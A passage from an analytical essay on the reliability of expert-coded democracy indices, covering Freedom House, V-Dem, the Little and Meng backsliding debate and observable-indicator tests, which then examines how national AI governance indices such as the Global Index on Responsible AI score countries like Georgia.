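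With so few analysts, it also matters who they are. In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (2025), Bush and Platas compared national and foreign experts, using V-Dem's data and their own survey on Uganda, and found that nationals gave more positive ratings in most cases. This is hard to reconcile with V-Dem's finding that coders are harsher on their own countries, but both results suggest that a different analyst might have proposed different scores. The people at the review meeting would have to notice this influence on the scores.

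### What readers can check

Freedom House publishes scores for every question since 2013, totals for the seven groups of questions since 2006, totals for political rights and civil liberties since 2003, and each country's status since the first edition. Since the 2018 edition, its country reports have also explained why individual scores changed.

Freedom House does not publish the scores that analysts first proposed, which of them the meeting changed, how strongly people disagreed, or a range of uncertainty. Readers therefore can't tell a 3 that everyone accepted at once from a 3 reached after an hour's argument. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2026) names fewer than 90 of the 134 analysts and doesn't match them to countries.

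Outsiders cannot calculate Freedom House's inter-coder reliability because the public data contain only one agreed score per question. Even the draft scores might not be enough, since with 134 analysts for 208 countries and territories, most cases probably have only one set of proposed scores. *A Brief Review of Democratic and Authoritarian Datasets* notes that neither Freedom House nor Polity publishes a reliability figure.

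Freedom House could easily make a rough estimate of agreement between analysts. If a second analyst separately scored 20 countries before the meetings, there would be 500 pairs of scores to compare. Publishing the first drafts would also show how often review changes the result. If it almost never does, the final score is mostly one person's judgement.

Because of budget constraints, Freedom House has cut many country reports in the 2025 and 2026 editions down to key developments, which makes them harder to check. The number of advisers also fell, from around 40 for the 2025 edition to 28 a year later. The scoring method hasn't changed, but its best justifications are outside challenge and written reasons, and there is now less of both.

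### Do US allies get better scores?

The most persistent criticism of Freedom House is that it rates countries friendly with the United States too generously. Comparing the ratings of allies and rivals can't test this, because many allies really are more democratic. In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias*, Nils Steiner (2014) tested whether a country's relations with the United States could explain the differences between Freedom House's ratings and those of other democracy indices. His measures of those relations included alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, aid and military conflict.

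Steiner found strong and consistent evidence of substantial bias for the years up to 1988. The results for the later period, for which most of the data end in 2000, were weaker and less consistent but still hinted at bias, and he warns against applying them to recent editions.

The break coincides with a change in 1989, when a larger team took over the ratings from Raymond Gastil, who had produced them alone. That fits the idea that review by more people reduces the influence of one person's leanings. But the Cold War ended at the same time, so comparing ratings before and after the break can't separate the two explanations.

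*The Politics of Rating Freedom* (Bush 2017) found that, from 1972 to 2004, countries that voted with the United States at the UN got higher ratings from Freedom House than from Polity.

The largest estimate comes from Royce, in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, which covers 2,864 country-years from 1972 to 2018. Royce put three things on scales from 0 to 100: Freedom House's rating, a measure of democracy built from two of Polity's components, and alignment with the United States, judged by UN votes and arms purchases. The regression gave roughly

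$$\text{Freedom House} = -4.8 + 0.65 \times \text{democracy} + 0.40 \times \text{alignment}.$$

The coefficient on alignment is thus 62% as large as the one on democracy. Taken literally, this estimate implies that two equally democratic countries at opposite ends of the alignment scale would differ by 40 points. The ratio rises from 41% in 1972–1991 to 84% in 2014–2018, whereas Steiner found a decline.

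Royce works at a university in Moscow, and Russia declared Freedom House an "undesirable organization" in 2024. The article is openly hostile, but its regression should be judged on its merits. The regression's main weakness is that it treats Polity as a perfect measure of democracy. Polity has errors, and if countries aligned with the United States tend to be more democratic, alignment will partly correct for them. Suppose Freedom House's ratings were exactly right, Polity's correlated with them at 0.88, as Royce's measure does, and alignment correlated with true democracy at 0.6. A regression would still give alignment a coefficient about a quarter the size of Polity's (with both on a common scale), even though Freedom House's ratings were unbiased.

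Alignment and democracy would have to correlate at around 0.8 to produce Royce's 62% in this way. That seems high, given how many dictatorships the United States supported during the Cold War, so some of the tilt is probably real. The rise since then is less convincing, because alignment and democracy may have become more closely correlated in recent decades.

Funding is the other ground for suspicion. By Royce's calculation, the US government's share of Freedom House's funding rose from about 38% in 1991–92 to 92% in 2020–21. These figures cover the whole organisation, which also runs programmes to support activists abroad. The 2026 report used no government money, according to Freedom House, and its donors include foundations, individuals, Google and Meta. The US administration cancelled most foreign aid programmes in 2025, which may explain the budget constraints.

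In reply to the charge of political bias, Freedom House says it vets analysts before hiring them, asks them to tie every proposed change to real events, and has colleagues and outside experts review the results. These are sensible precautions against one biased analyst, but they would do less about a bias that most of the analysts and reviewers shared. Asked whether it favours American or Western values, Freedom House points out that its questions derive from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That defends the standard, whereas Steiner tested whether Freedom House applies it equally to American allies and rivals.

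Freedom House's treatment of the United States is a better reply to the charge that it favours Washington. The country has lost 12 points since 2005, more than any other country rated Free over that period except Nauru and Bulgaria. An organisation that wanted to please Washington would hardly have done this, though it is little evidence of how Freedom House scores Washington's allies. The Heritage Foundation's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* (2018) makes a different complaint from the American right, that Freedom House's reports on five countries were biased against mainstream conservative parties. Tests based on alliances and UN votes can't settle that complaint.

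### Why indices that correlate still disagree

The Washington Post's *How do you measure democracy* plots Polity's and Freedom House's scores for Russia, which moved in opposite directions, one towards more democracy and the other towards less. By the turn of the century they had completely diverged. Yet across all countries the two indices correlate at 0.88, nearly as closely as V-Dem and Freedom House do.

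Both facts can be true because countries differ so much from one another. Anyone's index will put Finland far above North Korea, and gaps of that size dominate the correlation. Suppose true scores vary between countries with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that each of two indices adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{30^2}{30^2 + 10^2} = 0.90,$$

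but their scores for the same country typically differ by about 14 points.

The two indices agree less on yearly changes than on levels, because a country changes little from one year to the next. Only 21 countries' scores changed by 3 points or more in Freedom House's 2026 edition. If true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each index's error also shifts by about 2 points a year, the correlation between the two indices' changes would be $4/(4+4) = 0.5$. The levels would still correlate at 0.90.

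Elff and Ziaja (2018), in *Method Factors in Democracy Indicators*, found this pattern in real data. They used 23 democracy indicators from Freedom House, Polity, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit, covering 157 countries between 2006 and 2014. Their model splits each indicator into a part that reflects some aspect of democracy, a part common to indicators from the same source, and random error. The second part would be zero if sources had no influence, but they found it in all four. It was strongest in yearly changes. The sources agreed much better on a country's average over the whole period.

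Some of this disagreement comes from the different procedures. Freedom House usually waits for an event before it changes a score, and someone then has to persuade the others at a meeting. V-Dem's scores can change without an event or a meeting, sometimes just because a new coder has taken over. Gradually increasing pressure on the courts might therefore show up in one index years before the other.

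## Little and Meng: do coders share a bias that observable facts avoid?

Freedom House and V-Dem disagree about many countries, but both have reported in recent years that the world is becoming less democratic. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, put both indices on a 0-to-1 scale for the same 167 countries. V-Dem's average for electoral democracy fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022, and Freedom House's fell from 0.565 to 0.526. Because the two organisations work so differently, their agreement would normally be good evidence of a decline, but it is much weaker evidence if the coders at both became more pessimistic over the same years.

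In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argued that a bias shared by coders probably explains at least part of the decline in expert-coded democracy scores. They looked for a similar decline in facts that need little judgement, and mostly didn't find one.

### What the observable indicators show

Little and Meng count an indicator as observable if several well-informed experts would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote in a presidential election easily meets this standard, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair does not. The question's top rating allows for some human error and logistical trouble if this was "largely unintentional", and well-informed coders can disagree about what that means. When several V-Dem coders answer the same question, their ratings typically have a standard deviation of 20 to 25% of the scale, or almost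 a full point on a scale from 0 to 4.

Little and Meng define democracy narrowly, as free and fair elections whose losers accept the result, and most of their indicators concern elections. They reason that leaders who ban rivals, control the media or put loyalists in charge of counting votes do so to stay in power. If more leaders are doing these things successfully, incumbents should be losing less often. The data mostly start in 1980 and end around 2020.

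| Observable indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the incumbent party loses | Rose from 1980 to 2000, then no clear pattern |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | Falling |
| Ruling party's years in power, capped at 20 | Roughly constant |
| Executive controls every lawmaking house | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s, about 55% around 2010 after a slight rise |
| Several parties allowed and on the ballot (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
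| Suspended elections, opposition boycotts, breached term limits | Rare and stable |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Flat or rising slightly |
| Attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Term limits are a good example of how much we can learn from a count. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34. The numbers are alarming, but the rate was no higher at the end of the period than before.

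Little and Meng then averaged 12 indicators into a single index, leaving out the counts of journalists and of attempts to evade term limits. The index kept rising slowly after 2000 and was close to its highest level in 2020, while V-Dem's and Freedom House's averages fell modestly. When they weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but largely because of India and China.

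An average could hide declines in democracies behind improvements in dictatorships. Little and Meng checked for this by splitting the countries into these two groups, and the index was roughly flat in both over the past 20 years. They also found that fewer countries have had large changes in either direction in recent decades than around the end of the Cold War.

### Why coders might have become gloomier

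In Little and Meng's model, a common influence affects all coders' information or standards at once, and the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in this influence. In the notation used earlier, the shared error $b$ differs between editions, and V-Dem's model can't correct for that.

Little and Meng suggest several reasons why coders might share a bias. Phones and social media may make abuses easier to detect and publicise, so coders see more of them even if leaders behave as before. Standards may have risen, so coders judge the same conduct more harshly. Coders may also want to see a decline that fits a familiar story, particularly if they live in the United States and worry about democracy there. The people who care most about backsliding may be the most likely to volunteer as coders.

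As evidence, Little and Meng show that reports of undemocratic events increased from 2000 to a peak in 2019, and that the number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. New York Times articles and academic papers that mention democratic backsliding or erosion also multiplied. Coverage grew much faster than the scores fell, which they take as a sign that coverage drives at least part of the trend. The last few years fit this explanation less well, because event reports and New York Times articles both declined after 2019 or 2020 while V-Dem's average kept falling by nearly 0.01 a year. A mood among coders could outlast the coverage that created it, but the evidence would be stronger if the scores had stopped falling when coverage declined.

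Polity's scores for the United States are a more specific reason for suspicion. Polity lowered the country from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, below its score before women could vote. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Somalia's and Haiti's. Whatever one thinks of American politics in 2020, it is hard to believe that Polity's coders were using the same standard as before.

Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods that only a well-informed person would notice. But if leaders had become better at subtle manipulation, incumbents should be winning more often and by larger margins, and they aren't.

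### Two explanations for one gap

Let $\Delta z$ be the true change in the world's average level of democracy. The expert-coded average changes by $\Delta z + \Delta b$, where $\Delta b$ is the change in the coders' shared error. The observable average also has an error, because elections can make a country look more democratic than it is. Call this $u$, so that the observable average changes by $\Delta z + \Delta u$. The gap between the two trends is

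$$(\Delta z + \Delta u) - (\Delta z + \Delta b) = \Delta u - \Delta b.$$

The gap opens if coders become more pessimistic ($\Delta b$ is negative) or if the observable facts become more flattering ($\Delta u$ is positive). The true change cancels out of the gap, so comparing the two trends cannot show which explanation is right. That requires separate evidence about the coders or the facts.

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a reply by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, offers both kinds. Its ten writers include leaders of V-Dem, so they know the data very well but also have a strong interest in defending it.

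### Facts need judgement too

Recording even a simple fact takes judgment. For the size of the largest party in parliament, V-Dem's research assistants must decide how to treat independents and which source to believe when sources differ. Little and Meng took several of their indicators from NELDA, a dataset on elections whose compilers had two people code about a fifth of the cases. The two coders agreed in 58% to 98% of those cases, depending on the question, and in 83% on average. These figures are raw agreement, so they include some agreement by chance.

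Knutsen and colleagues also point out that a measure everyone can apply identically may still be a bad one. If we called a country democratic whenever its name included the word "Democratic", coders would agree perfectly, but they would classify North Korea as a democracy. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), the philosopher Sharon Crasnow argues that Little and Meng rely on the wrong notion of objectivity for a concept like democracy, and proposes "coherence objectivity" as a better one.

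The 12-item index produces some strange results. China scored a perfect 1.00 every year from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and full marks on each were fairly easy to get. Turkey got its highest score since 1980, 0.95, in the year of a military coup. Term limits can also mean opposite things in different countries. Rafael Correa abolished them in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralised power.

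Little and Meng had warned that the index summarises trends and should not be used to score countries, so these examples are a little unfair. Missing data are a more serious problem. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing for 43% of country-years, and gaps are more common where V-Dem reports a decline. If V-Dem is right about those countries, the observable averages leave out some of the places where democracy is eroding.

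The reply's central argument is about $u$. Knutsen and colleagues say that elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually while leaving elections formally intact. Ballot stuffing and bans on opposition parties are easy to count, so a clever leader avoids them. Even a good fraud test can stop working once researchers publish it. Officials who invent vote totals tend to choose certain digits too often, which researchers can look for, but officials who know the method can learn to randomise the digits.

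### Tests for growing pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues call Little and Meng's hypothesis "bad-vibes bias", and they looked for signs of it in V-Dem's data.

Between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries clearly declined on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no clear change. If coders had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. In the declining countries, ratings of censorship, free expression and the treatment of civil society fell most often, and ratings of vote buying fell least often. These results rule out a bias that lowers every score by the same amount, but they are weaker evidence against a change in standards. V-Dem's coders answer in whole numbers, so slightly stricter coders would change their rating only if the country was already close to the line between two points. Scores would then drop in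 a few countries and stay the same in most. If the pessimism came from news about censorship, ratings of censorship would fall most.

V-Dem's coders can revise their old ratings when they return each year. Knutsen and colleagues reason that a coder who was becoming gloomier would come to see earlier ratings as too generous and lower them. On the 23 expert-coded questions behind the electoral democracy index, fewer than 1.4% of coders changed any rating in 2019 or later, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. But a coder who applied a stricter standard to every past year would lower all the years together, which would not create a false decline. A false decline comes from coders who become stricter and leave their old ratings alone, and nearly all of V-Dem's coders leave theirs alone.

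They also checked whether countries' yearly changes had become more alike, as one might expect if a common mood were driving them. If anything, the changes had become more varied. This too is weak evidence against a shared mood, because a mood that lowered every country's score by the same amount would leave the spread of the changes unchanged.

Their argument about timing is weaker than it first looks. They say academic papers on backsliding can't have caused V-Dem's ten-year declines, which became more common from about 2000, years before the surge in papers. But V-Dem's original coders rated the whole period up to 2012 in one exercise, so they would have rated 2005 no earlier than about 2012, when talk of backsliding had already begun to spread.

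*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly polls American political scientists about democracy. Most of the researchers belong to the group. In mid-2023 they asked 544 of these political scientists, 44 of whom had coded for V-Dem, about the project. Experts whom V-Dem had invited gave higher democracy ratings than the rest for 12 of 13 countries, and those willing to code gave higher ratings than the unwilling for all 13. V-Dem therefore probably does not recruit unusually pessimistic political scientists. Experts who took part in many Bright Line Watch surveys were also no more pessimistic than those who took part in one. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons might not detect a shift in standards across the whole profession.

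All of these tests compare some coders or countries with others, so they cannot detect a mood that affects everyone equally. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the coders of a country became stricter together for some years, their own model probably could not correct for it.

### Little and Meng's answer

Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, replied that none of their critics had disputed their main finding that measures of electoral competition have not declined. They asked why, if leaders are weakening rights and the press, those leaders are not staying in power longer. Perhaps few leaders are trying to do this, or perhaps many are and voters punish them for it. Expert scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

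They were also unconvinced by the claim that every fact involves judgement, since V-Dem itself separates the variables it calls factual from those it gives to country experts, and its model assumes that only the expert-coded ones contain error. They seem to be right. Agreement of 83% on the facts of an election is imperfect, but a vote share can't drift with the news as a coder's idea of "largely unintentional" can.

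Little and Meng accept that no test so far addresses the bias they have in mind, and compare this to a study that controls for many confounding factors but may still have missed one. They also object that researchers would not normally announce an effect within their own margin of error, yet the decline in the global average often falls within it. This is fair for the global average, but a small average decline can hide large declines in some countries. V-Dem's fall of 0.037 since 2012 is equivalent to about 31 of the 167 countries each losing a fifth of the scale while the rest stay the same.

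### An experiment on V-Dem's coders

V-Dem added a short survey to its 2024 coding round, and 334 coders, about a fifth of those eligible, completed it. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to test whether pessimism about the world affects coders' judgements of their own country. Little and Meng commented on the design.

The survey asked how democracy had changed over the past decade in the world and in the coder's main country, using five answers from "substantially declined" to "substantially increased". Of the coders, 88% thought global democracy had declined, and 68% expected it to decline further. Coders who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their main country. This correlation doesn't show which opinion caused the other, because a coder who watches one country deteriorate may assume that others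 are deteriorating too.

Marquardt and colleagues therefore randomized the order of the questions. About half of the coders answered the question about the world first, and the rest began with their own country. The researchers also asked about the quality of restaurants in each coder's own country, which has no obvious connection to global democracy. The results use a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase), in steps of 0.25.

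| Change in the coder's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the world first made coders gloomier about restaurants. It also made them slightly gloomier about democracy, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that coders can keep their feelings about the world out of judgements in their own field.

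The results don't support so firm a conclusion. The interval for democracy extends to −0.11, so it includes the −0.08 found for restaurants. The estimated difference between the two effects is 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so there is no good evidence that they differ. The researchers calculated that a survey of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05. The experiment does suggest that any effect of question order is small, probably under half a step on the answer scale.

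Question order is also a weak substitute for years of shared news. It briefly reminds coders of something that 88% of them already believe. Those who began with their own country had lived through the same decade of headlines, so if the headlines had made everyone more pessimistic, both groups would be equally affected and the comparison would show no difference. Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment may be weak, a concern they credit to Meng, but reply that it was strong enough to change opinions about restaurants. That is true, but slightly awkward for their case, because it shows that pessimism about democracy can affect an unrelated judgement.

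Marquardt and colleagues also compared coders' opinions with changes in their V-Dem ratings between 2012 and 2023. Among coders of the same country, the liberal democracy ratings of those most optimistic about the world changed more favourably than the ratings of those most pessimistic about it, by 0.09 of the scale. When coders were compared by their views of their own country instead, the difference was 0.16. Marquardt and colleagues therefore think that pessimism about the world plays a minor role at most.

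But the decline in dispute is also minor. On these questions, the average rating fell by only 0.03 of the scale. The average view of the world was 0.18, where 0.5 is neutral. If the whole correlation were causal, coders with a neutral view would have rated their countries about

$$0.09 \times (0.50 - 0.18) \approx 0.03$$

higher, which would cancel the average fall. The true effect is probably much smaller, because some of the correlation must run from the coder's country to the coder's view of the world. A neutral view would also be the wrong one if the world really is becoming less democratic. Still, an effect too small to matter for any one country's score can be large enough to produce a small global trend.

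### Recent events and national loyalties

Other research shows that circumstances do affect coders' judgement. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, used V-Dem's records of when each coder entered each rating to study how coders rate the past. When something dramatic has just happened in a country, coders rate its earlier years differently. The effect is small and appears mainly on questions directly related to the event. Weidmann finds this reassuring, and it is for single countries, but his method looks for the effects of events in particular countries, so it is not designed to detect a mood shared by coders of every country at once.

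Bush and Platas found that nationals usually rate their countries more generously than outsiders do. In V-Dem's data, which cover nearly 2,300 coders and 180 countries, this gap was largest in the richer countries of the Global North. Bush and Platas chose Uganda for their survey because experts were likely to disagree about it. In 2005 Ugandans voted to restore multiparty elections and parliament abolished presidential term limits, so a coder could reasonably see that year as a step forward or a step back.

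Bush and Platas offer three explanations and find some support for each. Nationals get different news, they may have a different idea of what democracy is, and people tend to favour their own group. Bush and Platas don't claim to know which group is more accurate. For trends, that matters less than whether the mix of coders stays the same. If nationals rate their country 5 points higher than outsiders do on a 100-point scale, replacing two outsiders with two nationals on a panel of five raises the average by 2 points. V-Dem's model would treat some of this rise as a difference in thresholds, but a simple average, which many smaller indices use, would show an improvement.

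They also surveyed policy elites. American and European respondents trusted ratings by international experts more than ratings by Ugandans, while Ugandan respondents trusted both about equally. People who produce an index to influence Western donors therefore have a reason to prefer ratings by international experts, whether or not those ratings are accurate.

### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

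Weitzel and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. They collected 26 observable indicators, mostly about elections, such as parties' seat shares, the number of consecutive elections held and whether power changed hands. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each index's scores from these indicators. They trained it only on years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. They then used the indicators for 2000 to 2022 to predict what each index's scores would have been if their earlier relationship with the indicators had continued.

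This avoids a weakness of Little and Meng's index, which gives every indicator the same weight. The random forest learns from past scores that some facts matter more than others. The average scores and predictions for selected years were:

| Year | V-Dem: actual | V-Dem: predicted | Freedom House: actual | Freedom House: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
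| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

For V-Dem, the predictions match the actual scores closely until about 2013. The predictions then keep rising until 2017, while V-Dem's average falls. Both have declined since 2017, the predictions by 0.011 and V-Dem's average by 0.027. Weitzel and colleagues stress that almost all of V-Dem's averages lie within the uncertainty of the predictions. Polity's scores and predictions match even more closely, up to the point where Polity's data end.

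Freedom House's average, by contrast, has fallen by 0.060 since 2005, while the observable facts predict a rise of 0.034. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded some questions and coding guidelines and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes altered what a given score means, and they doubt that the ratings reliably track change over time. They found a similar break in the early 1990s, after Raymond Gastil stopped producing the ratings alone. This suggests that a change of method can distort a trend as much as a change in coders' mood, and is probably easier to prevent.

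Weitzel and colleagues tested whether a model that learned from decades in which democracy was mostly spreading could predict a decline. When they trained it on earlier periods of growth, it predicted the downturns between the world wars and in the 1970s well. They got nearly the same results when they ended the training period in 2005 or 2010.

The method still can't separate $\Delta b$ from $\Delta u$. If leaders now damage democracy in ways that don't show up in elections, the old relationship between facts and scores no longer holds, and the predictions will be too optimistic. Weitzel and colleagues, like Little and Meng, argue that serious restrictions on the media should eventually help incumbents at the polls. But the predictions for Hungary, among other countries, are clearly more optimistic than V-Dem's scores, and Little and Meng themselves name Hungary as a case of real backsliding.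 In Hungary, at least, coders probably saw something that the facts don't capture.

*Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2026), which describes the method in full, promotes it as cheap, transparent and easy to update. The method also avoids the careless mistakes of individual coders, but it inherits any bias that coders had throughout the training period because it learns to imitate their scores. Two of the four people behind the 2024 analysis, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, are also among the V-Dem researchers who replied to Little and Meng. The 2024 analysis still found some support for Little and Meng's suspicion, and their involvement makes that finding more credible.

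### What would settle it

The most direct test of whether standards have risen would be to give coders the same case twice, years apart. V-Dem could use its existing vignettes, which describe invented countries. If coders who rated a vignette 3 in 2016 now rate it 2, they have become stricter, because the case hasn't changed. Comparing the same coders at both dates would keep turnover from affecting the result. The test would miss coders who keep the same standards but hear about more abuses.

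Little and Meng point to work by Christopher Fariss on human rights. Fariss argued that monitors have become better at finding abuses, so coders who rely on their reports rate governments more harshly than they would have for the same conduct in the past. His statistical model estimates how standards change by comparing ratings with records that are not subject to the same drift. Such records are hard to find for press freedom or judicial independence, because the debate is about whether the facts we can count still mean what they used to.

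More facts about rights would help. Little and Meng suggest collecting data on state ownership of the media, attacks on judges and new limits on civil liberties. Democratic Erosion (2025) has released a seventh version of its dataset of such events, in which coders classify who acted and whom the action targeted. But a count of events based on published reports rises when journalists pay more attention, and Little and Meng used an earlier version of this dataset to show that coverage had grown. Counts of formal acts, such as laws, court rulings and licence refusals, should be less sensitive to coverage.

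A larger experiment would also be worth doing. V-Dem would need about 1,050 coders, three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. An even better experiment would have them read a realistic selection of news over several weeks and then answer actual V-Dem questions. Even this would measure only how much extra exposure changes coders who have already had years of it.

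### When a field has one mood

If some coders are too pessimistic and others too generous, much of the error averages out, but none of it does if they all get their outlook from the same discussion, because they then err in the same direction.

Democracy research has several rival indices, coders in almost every country, a century of ratings and public election results. AI policy has much less of this. The field is young, and the people who know enough to score a country's AI governance probably read many of the same reports and follow the same few laws. If these experts went from admiring voluntary principles to expecting binding rules, a country's score on the same question could fall from "yes" to "partially" even though its policies had not changed. The opposite shift could raise it again. Counts of AI laws would not reveal the mistake, because they don't measure how good the laws are,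 and AI governance does not yet have an observable outcome comparable to an incumbent losing an election and leaving office.

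## Scores for countries' AI governance

Most of the quoted scores for national AI governance come from four publishers. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, and Oxford Insights produces the Government AI Readiness Index. A group of Beijing institutes produces the AGILE Index, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, sorts countries into tiers. V-Dem, by comparison, aims for five coders per country because its measurement model needs several to distinguish strict coders from careless ones. None of the four publishers reports using close to that many coders, and none appears to publish a figure for inter-coder reliability.

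| Index | Countries | What it covers | Who codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | 135 | Rights-protecting AI policies and their implementation, civil society, enabling conditions | One researcher per country, then reviewers |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 195 | How well a government can harness AI for the public | Oxford Insights, largely from other organisations' data |
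| AGILE Index, 2025 | 40 | AI development, governance environment, policy instruments, effectiveness | A team of 13 in Beijing |
| Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values | 30 at first, 50 by 2021 | Whether AI policy fits democratic values | A network of more than 100 experts in 2021 |

### One researcher per country

The Global Center on AI Governance's team hired 135 local experts, one for each country, to collect evidence for all the indicators it researches itself, according to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes training in September 2025 and an open call that drew more than 1,000 applicants. It also mentions two other groups, country research coordinators and global reviewers.

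The recruitment notice, *Invitation to Collaborate* (2025), asked for researchers with a master's degree or doctorate, and estimated 20 hours of training and 40 to 60 hours of data collection and review per country. For 135 countries, that is 8,100 to 10,800 hours, or roughly five or six years of one person's work, not counting the coordinators and global reviewers. Five researchers per country would take 40,000 hours or more, which is a lot for a think tank with a staff of 13 that depends on Canadian and British development grants. A second researcher in every seventh country would be enough to estimate inter-coder reliability, and would add only about 15% to the hours.

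The researchers also have only five to seven minutes for each data point, since the Center counts more than 68,000 of them, or about 500 per country. (The figure in its annual report is more than 100,000, so the total presumably depends on what counts as a data point.) Many must be trivial, such as a date or a link, but others require judging whether a strategy really addresses children's rights or only mentions children.

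Reviewers can open a document the researcher cited and reject it, but they will find it much harder to notice one the researcher never found, especially if it exists only in the local language. Review therefore probably removes more mistaken "yes" answers than mistaken "no" answers, and a country with a hurried researcher will tend to score too low.

### How Georgia got 17.83

The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, gave Georgia 17.83 points out of 100 and ranked it 60th of 138 countries. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024) sets out the documents behind the score. IDFI, a Georgian organisation that campaigns for freedom of information, was one of the index's 16 regional hubs. It covered 12 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and helped to refine and pilot the method.

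For *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the work on Georgia began with a researcher completing a questionnaire of 1,862 questions, 98 for each of 19 themes, covering November 2021 to November 2023. For every theme, the researcher looked for government frameworks (such as laws and strategies), government actions, and initiatives by universities, companies and civil society.

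Georgia had no national AI strategy. Its main framework was an order from the president of the National Bank on managing the risks of statistical, AI and machine-learning models. The order applies only to finance, but it counted towards five of the nine themes under "responsible AI governance" and towards the theme on bias and discrimination. The other important document was the data protection law, which lets people contest decisions made by "automatic means" but never mentions AI. Georgia's adherence to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI counted as international cooperation.

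A different coder could reasonably have rejected either Georgian document. The AGILE Index, for example, normally excludes general data protection laws with no provisions on AI, unless there is clear evidence that they cover AI cases.

A team of quality assessors then reviewed the answers. The Center scored each theme from 0 to 100 for each of the three kinds of evidence, averaged across themes and adjusted the results with outside data. Georgia ended up with 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for other initiatives. Adams and colleagues say that each of these pillars has its own weight, and weights of 40%, 40% and 20% reproduce Georgia's total exactly:

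$$0.4 \times 28.30 + 0.4 \times 7.93 + 0.2 \times 16.69 = 17.83$$

With these weights, a full frameworks score on one theme contributes up to $0.4 \times 100/19 \approx 2.1$ points to the total, before the adjustment. Frameworks contributed 11.3 of Georgia's 17.8 points, and the central bank's order supported six themes. If an assessor had ruled that this banking regulation was not a national AI framework, Georgia would have lost a large part of its score. IDFI's account doesn't show whether the assessors changed any answers.

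The adjustment is a coefficient built from World Bank measures of the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption, and from Freedom House's ratings of free expression and association. It was meant to reflect how effective a law or initiative is likely to be, so the same AI law earns fewer points in a country with weak courts. This is reasonable, but a country's AI score can also change because Freedom House's analysts have revised their assessment of its press freedom, even if its AI policies have not changed.

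Georgia's better results came mainly from universities and civil society, which IDFI praises for their activity. IDFI is itself a civil society organization, as were many of the other hubs. People who work in a sector know best what it has done, but they are also the most likely to notice and value its projects, and the assessors would have had to allow for that.

### What the second edition changed

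For 2026 the Center revised the questionnaire after consulting regional experts, and streamlined the review. Five dimensions replaced the original three, and 23 questionnaire indicators replaced the 19 themes. The Center also reorganized the three pillars, which now cover AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. The first pillar now covers both laws and their implementation, but coders record more clearly whether a framework exists and whether anyone is carrying it out.

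The Global Center on AI Governance promised comparisons over time in its *Open Call* (2025), which sought someone to rebuild the index's website. Adeleke and colleagues compare only matching topics. On average, the number of topics that a Global South country's frameworks covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7, and the Global North average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. This is a much better comparison than one between ranks, but a change of researcher can still affect it. Each edition has only one researcher per country, so readers can't tell whether a country's count rose because its government did more or because a new researcher was more diligent. The Center says it has "identified" 306 new cases of a country with a framework on a topic, but either a better search or a new law would raise that number.

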